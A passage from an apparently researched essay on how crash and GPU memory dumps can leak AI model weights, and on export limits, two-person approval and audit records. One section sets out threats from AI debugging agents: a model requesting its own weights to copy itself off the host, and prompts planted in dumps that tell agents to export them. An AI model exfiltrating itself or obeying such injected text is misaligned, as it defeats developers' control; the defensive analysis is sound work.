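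| MaxUse | The disk space that all saved dumps may take up | 10 per cent of the disk |
| KeepFree | The disk space that must stay free | 15 per cent of the disk |

These defaults protect the disk, but they are far too high to protect weights. Thirty-two gibibytes is about 34 gigabytes, more than 300 times the example's cap of 0.1 gigabytes. On a host with a ten-terabyte disk, MaxUse allows a terabyte of dumps, enough for the entire example model. MaxUse also doesn't limit the total amount dumped over time, because systemd deletes old dumps to make room for new ones, and someone may already have copied the old ones elsewhere.

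systemd-coredump can still write a dump to disk after an operator lowers its settings. If Storage is set to "none", it keeps no dump but still writes one temporarily to extract the call stack. Setting ProcessSizeMax to 0 as well prevents this and leaves only a log entry. If the operator lowers ProcessSizeMax but not ExternalSizeMax, the program may save a large, dangerous dump without extracting the call stack, which is the engineer's most useful piece of evidence.

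A dump that exceeds a limit may also be truncated rather than discarded, and a truncated dump can still hold weights. In the earlier example of a 140-gigabyte model with 40 gigabytes offloaded to CPU memory, a dump that stops at 34 gigabytes could contain almost a quarter of the model. It may be of little use to the engineer, because the main thread's call stack is usually near the end of the file and so is among the first things lost.

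The number of dumps matters as much as their size. By default, Linux sets no limit on how many dumps it pipes to systemd-coredump at once. If eight worker processes crash together, their dumps could total 256 GiB even if each one stays within 32 GiB. An administrator can set a maximum in /proc/sys/kernel/core_pipe_limit, and Linux then skips the excess dumps and notes them in its log. But the maximum applies only to simultaneous crashes, so a program that crashes once an hour can still produce a dump every time.

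The systemd settings don't apply to NVIDIA's GPU core dumps, and NVIDIA's options don't include a maximum size. Lowering the Linux settings makes accidents less likely, but an intruder with administrator rights can raise them again, so something outside the host has to enforce the budget.

### What Anthropic has put in place

Anthropic has described such an outside limit in more detail than most AI developers. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) includes limits on outbound bandwidth among more than 100 new security controls and describes them as more experimental than the rest. The company expected to lower the permitted rate over time until a thief who had compromised much of its systems would still find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed. In the terms of the formula, Anthropic wants T to exceed the time to detection, but outsiders can't calculate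 T because the company has never published the rate.

The same document lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" as remaining work, but doesn't specify whether any of those exceptions were for diagnostic files. It also names controls that outside companies must have to run Anthropic's models, such as audit logs and multi-factor authentication. It doesn't name bandwidth limits, although the list may be incomplete. A fleet-wide budget would ideally include those companies' hosts, since they hold the same weights.

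In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic listed bandwidth limits first among ten notable controls and said they make stealing "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. Another control on the list stops weights from going to cloud storage outside the company's security perimeter. That control would help with a forgotten dump only if it applies to all files from the inference hosts, not just those labelled as weights.

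The bandwidth limits were still on the list in August 2026, according to the security blog rud.is, whose *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) interprets the next report. Anthropic had redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six, so the bandwidth limits may have an undisclosed weakness. Both reports say the controls are not meant to stop highly capable state attackers or sophisticated insiders. An engineer with standing access to inference hosts could well count as a sophisticated insider.

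A later change goes further than a speed limit, which still lets anything out slowly. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) reports that the company has set its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default, as part of a security effort that began in April. An engineer who wants to export a dump therefore needs a route that someone has deliberately allowed, and that route is a natural place to count bytes.

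The next step would be to cut the network connection altogether. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By 19 October it had built prototype isolated environments, without matching physical security, to measure how much they would slow its staff down. It planned to run inference systems in isolated environments "in the near future".

### A cap built into hardware

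Thiergart and colleagues propose putting the hardware cap at the boundary of the weight enclave. The operator would set the rate based on the model's size and the attackers it expects, and would also monitor the traffic, including for data hidden inside innocent-looking messages. The draft gives no figure for the rate, and an appendix lists the thresholds as an open question.

A figure is hard to give because a hardware cap on the whole boundary can't distinguish a diagnostic file from a model's answers, so it has to be high enough for both. If an enclave contains 100 hosts that each send out 3.5 gigabytes of text a day, the cap must allow 350 gigabytes a day, and the example model could leak in about three days at r = 1. Thiergart and colleagues instead consider a company that uses its best models mainly for its own research. They suggest reducing the traffic by removing a model's intermediate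 reasoning from its answers, or by combining results inside the enclave before sending them out. A public service would probably need a separate, much slower line for diagnostic files, with its own cap.

At 2 gigabytes a day, a 125-gigabyte GPU core dump would take about two months to send over that line. Under the draft's rule for larger transfers, the dump would leave on encrypted physical media, such as a hand-carried drive. The rule also covers transfers between enclaves, which Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites.

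For diagnostic files, the rule moves the risk from the network to the drive. One ordinary drive can hold all eight dumps, and therefore the whole example model, so a single trip can carry more data than the fleet's limit of 2 gigabytes a day would allow in a year. Encryption protects the data if someone steals the drive on the way, but whoever holds the key at the other end can still read it. Once a file travels by drive, its size no longer protects it, and security depends on who approved the transfer and who can open the file.

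## Who should be allowed to export a diagnostic file?

A full memory dump should go only where the developer would be willing to send the weights themselves. In practice, this rules out almost every export of a full dump. For smaller files, two people other than the engineer who requested the export should decide whether to allow it.

RAND's 2024 recommendations don't mention dumps, but one of their rules fits dumps well. From the second of RAND's five security levels upward, nobody may copy weights into an arbitrary file on an arbitrary file system. A full GPU core dump in a shared debugging directory is such a copy. The company must either prevent these copies or regularly search its network for them.

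Whether someone may export a file should depend on the file's type, because people can be wrong about what it contains. Microsoft already had a policy in 2023 that key material must stay in production, but such a policy doesn't stop staff from exporting a dump they mistakenly believe has no keys in it. Microsoft now prohibits taking any crash dump material out of production, whatever staff think it contains. The published rule lists no one who can grant an exception.

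Taken literally, the principle would also block a 35-megabyte dump whose registers hold a few weights. RAND doubts that 1 per cent of a model's weights would be of much use to a thief, but warns that a quarter might be. Thirty-five megabytes is 0.0035 per cent of a one-terabyte model, so the company can reasonably export such a file if it counts the file towards its export total.

### The people who handle a dump

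Anyone who triggers a full dump copies the weights in that memory. At RAND's third security level, every deliberate copy of the full weights needs approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer, and at most 20 people may have the ability to make copies. If a model is split across eight GPUs, the rule as worded wouldn't cover a dump from one of them, even though dumps from all eight together make a full copy.

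Crashes are unplanned, so a company can apply its approval rules to the setting that makes a crash produce a full dump. Two people should have to approve turning on this setting for a host with real weights, and the setting should expire after about a week. A dump that an engineer requests from a running program needs its own approval.

Anyone who can read a dump can usually read the weights too. RAND points out that popular debugging software gives full access to weights and therefore fails its third security level. To meet that level, people who read dumps would have to work on an isolated network, which at most 50 people may use, or through a system that limits how much data they can take out. For such a system, RAND suggests a quota of one gigabyte a month per person, with perhaps 50 accounts. An intruder who controlled all 50 could take 600 gigabytes in a year, while one dishonest reader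 could take only 12, so the quota works much better against the single reader.

The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how many people should have access to weights. Some wanted no more than the low tens, while others thought reducing access that far was unnecessary or unworkable. Whatever the limit, if any engineer on the debugging team can open a full dump, more people have access to the weights than the official list shows.

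The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues would require two authorised people to approve operations on weights. At least one would have to be a custodian, someone with the highest of five staff clearance levels. The company would rescreen staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. Staff at the highest level would also accept limits on later employment. Thiergart and colleagues consider the second approver especially important because private companies can't vet staff as thoroughly as a government can.

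A good pair would be a custodian and an engineer who knows the inference software. The engineer can judge whether the fault requires this file, and the custodian is under less pressure to end the outage. The NIST text that the draft reproduces suggests rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two people to collude.

Software should enforce the rule. The draft suggests splitting a secret between the approvers. For example, the host could encrypt the dump with a random key K, give one approver a random number A of the same length and the other B = K ⊕ A, and then erase K. Here ⊕ compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ. Since A ⊕ B = K, the approvers can recover the key together, but neither can learn anything about K alone. This doesn't protect the dump if someone can copy an unencrypted version from the host's disk.

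The place that receives a dump needs the same protection as the place it came from. At Microsoft, the production environment blocks email, video calls and web browsing. The corporate network, where engineers did their debugging, allowed all three. Microsoft acknowledges that these tools expose staff to phishing and malware.

A file without weights can go somewhere less protected, but it may still reveal how the model works. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) supplements RAND's 2024 security levels with new ones for the techniques and know-how behind a model, which can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A company may choose a high level for its weights and a lower one for its techniques, so it could have a strict rule for exporting memory images and a looser one for profiling traces.

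### Which rules mention dumps?

The detailed rules about approval don't mention dumps, which appear only in short rules. CWE-528, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes leaving a core dump where unauthorised people can reach it. The US Defense Department's configuration guides for Red Hat servers require administrators to switch core dumps off unless they have documented a need for them with the system's security officer.

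| Rule | Does it mention dumps? | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's present debugging rule | Yes | Crash dump material stays in production |
| US defence configuration guides | Yes | Core dumps stay off unless there is a documented need |
| CWE-528 | Yes | Developers protect core dumps from unauthorised access |
| NIST SP 800-53, on dual authorisation and exfiltration | No | Two people approve the actions that the organisation lists, and the organisation prevents deliberate and accidental leaks |
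| Draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues | No | Two people, including a custodian, approve operations on weights |
| RAND's 2024 recommendations | No, though they mention debugging software | Several people approve each full copy, and few people have direct access |

None of the three that mention dumps was written with GPUs in mind. The defence guides set the Linux limit on core dump size to zero, which should also stop AMD's GPU core dumps but not NVIDIA's, so a server could pass the inspection and still write out all of its GPU memory.

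NIST lets each organisation choose which actions need two approvals, so an AI company could comply fully without including memory dumps. It should require two approvals to enable full dumps, request one manually or export one.

The draft standard is a target for the future. Leading AI companies do not yet meet it, according to *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page about the SL5 Task Force published by the group itself, which wrote the draft.

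### An outage at night

Suppose a fault takes a model offline at three in the morning, and the only engineer awake wants to send the dump to a colleague who has the right tools at home. Every hour of delay harms users, possibly including a hospital. NIST advises organisations to consider the risk of requiring two approvals when public safety depends on an immediate response.

On the other hand, a two-person rule exists to check people like a tired engineer working alone under pressure. An intruder who has stolen that engineer's account could also crash the server on purpose when nobody else is watching. NIST's caution concerns public and environmental safety, which few outages threaten.

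Refusing the export is the better rule, mainly because the engineer rarely needs it to restore the service. They can save the dump inside the weight enclave, go back to the previous software version or move users to other hosts. They can also send a short text report out if the company has already approved that type of report. Analysis of the full dump can usually wait until morning.

If an export can't wait, the engineer should be able to wake an approver. RAND expects a qualified security team to be on call at all hours even at its second security level. With two approvers on call at any time, each would be on call for about 17 hours a week if there were 20 approvers and about 34 hours if there were ten, so a very short list of approvers makes night cover harder.

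### A chip vendor that asks for the full dump

The vendor has a good argument too. Only its engineers have the driver's source code and the chip's internal documentation. A fault in the driver or the chip could be corrupting answers on every host the developer runs and on other companies' hosts. If the fault is rare, the dump may be the only evidence anyone gets for months.

But the developer can't take the weights back once the vendor has them. A confidentiality agreement lets the developer sue, but that helps little if attackers breach the vendor's support system, as they did Okta's. A vendor that collected full dumps from several AI companies would also hold parts of all their models, which would make it an attractive target. RAND's third security level gives no third-party service access to weights. Its fourth forbids access by any third party and calls for staff to report suspected breaches,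 to the FBI if a senior company official is involved.

The developer should refuse to send the full dump and offer to run the vendor's tests instead. The vendor writes a script, and the developer reviews it, runs it inside the enclave and sends back only the text output. Each round may take days, and the vendor's engineers will be frustrated that they can't test a new idea right away. If several rounds fail, an escorted visit to the enclave is still safer than sending the file.

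If a developer that hasn't adopted RAND's third level decides to send the dump anyway, it should check that the vendor will guard the file as carefully as the developer guards its weights, and get the names of the people who will open it.

### A cloud provider that owns the host

A cloud provider may be able to copy memory without the developer's permission or help, because it controls the building, the hardware and often the software underneath the developer's virtual machine.

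The provider also has legitimate reasons to want diagnostic files. A failing GPU or a bug in the virtualisation software can affect other customers, and the provider's staff need to examine these faults to repair them. The developer has already trusted the provider with the weights by running the model there, so sharing one more file may seem to make no difference.

A cloud provider's support staff don't need a readable copy of a machine's memory to keep it running. Several large cloud providers also develop competing models. RAND's third security level calls for a cloud network reserved for sensitive data, and for machines that the developer shares with no other organisation. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet the requirements of the fourth level, though a more customised one might.

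The contract should specify, before any fault occurs, who may export a diagnostic file. The provider can export error counts, temperatures and hardware logs without asking the developer, but a memory image needs the developer's two approvals. Confidential computing can enforce part of this by making memory images taken from outside the virtual machine unreadable.

Repairs need a separate clause because a forgotten dump can leave the building on a broken server's disk. Unlike GPU memory, which loses its contents soon after the power goes off, a disk keeps its data. The developer should encrypt the disk with a key that the provider doesn't have, or require the provider to destroy the disk.

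### An AI agent that asks for the file

An AI agent can search a dump faster than a person and is available at any hour. If agents do most of the debugging, requiring a person to decide on every file will slow all of that work. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft mainly for companies close to fully automating AI research, where such delays would be a serious drawback.

The strongest reason to refuse is that the agent may run on the same model that the faulty host serves. It would then be requesting a copy of its own weights, and an approver could not reliably tell a genuine repair from an attempt by the model to copy itself off the host.

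Even a well-behaved debugging agent can be misled by an outsider. Dumps often contain users' prompts, so an outsider could send a prompt that tells any agent reading the dump to export it, then try to crash the server to produce a dump. Thiergart and colleagues warn of similar attacks on AI systems that review code, and say the best available defences don't stop sophisticated attackers.

An agent also shouldn't count as one of the two approvers. The draft's clearance levels are written for a person who can fill in a background questionnaire, give references and report foreign contacts. A second agent wouldn't help much if both ran on the same model, because text that fooled one would probably fool the other.

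The agent can still do most of the diagnostic work. It can read text reports and propose scripts, which people review, sign and run inside the enclave. It may request an export, but two people should decide, using the gateway's measurements and not just the agent's summary. They should consider its requests collectively, since many small answers can add up to a large part of a weight matrix.

The company also has to limit how many requests agents make. If they file 200 a day and each takes five minutes to check, an approver would need almost 17 hours to check them all, and will soon approve everything without checking. A limit of ten a day would leave time to read each one.

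### A worked approval record

Suppose the chip vendor has accepted a smaller file: a GPU core dump from one H100 without the GPU's main memory. The record of the export might look like this:

| Entry | Example | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| File type | GPU core dump, confirmed by the gateway | Someone labels a memory image as a profiling trace |
| Capture settings | All five options that leave out memory; driver version; zero bytes of global memory written | An old driver or another program ignores the options |
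| Size | 38,214,656 bytes, against an expected maximum of 40 million | A full dump goes out by mistake, or someone adds data to the file |
| Hash | SHA-256 value, calculated by the gateway | Someone swaps the file after approval |
| Destination | One named system at the vendor and two named engineers | The file ends up on shared storage |
| Requester and approvers | One engineer asks; a custodian and a different engineer approve, with times | One insider, or one stolen account, exports the file alone |
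| Deletion date | 30 days after delivery, with written confirmation | Forgotten copies pile up |
| Record retention | Five years, on a system where nobody can edit entries | Investigators find that the logs have gone |

The gateway should fill in as much of this as it can. An intruder who controls the host can report false capture settings, so the gateway needs to open the dump and check which kinds of memory it contains. The gateway should refuse an encrypted file unless it has the key.

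A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the whole file, and changing a single byte changes it. The gateway calculates the hash before the approvers look at the file and again as the file leaves. If the two values differ, the export stops. A matching hash shows only that this is the file they approved, so it can't catch anything a careless review missed.

Deletion is the hardest entry to enforce, because the developer has to trust the vendor to do it. The request should cover backups, unpacked archives and any merged file made for a debugger. On its own systems, the developer can encrypt each dump with a separate key and destroy that key on the deletion date, much as Apple's machines do at every restart.

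The record should last much longer than the dump, or the company may be left without evidence, as Microsoft was. NIST's control on keeping audit records doesn't set a period, so each organisation must choose one. Five years is about twice the time between the 2021 crash in Microsoft's account and the discovery of the intrusion.

Keeping export records for five years takes little storage. At 20 exports a day, that is 36,500 records, or about 73 megabytes at two kilobytes each. The logs of who opened each copy are larger but should be kept with the records. From its second security level upward, RAND calls for logs that nobody can edit. At the fourth, hardware has to enforce this, for example through a one-way connection to a separate network, so that even an intruder with administrator rights can't erase the evidence.

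The hash is also worth keeping for the full five years. If a dump turns up on an outside server long after its deletion date, investigators can calculate its hash and look it up. If they find an exact match, they can see which export the dump came from, who approved it and where it was supposed to go.
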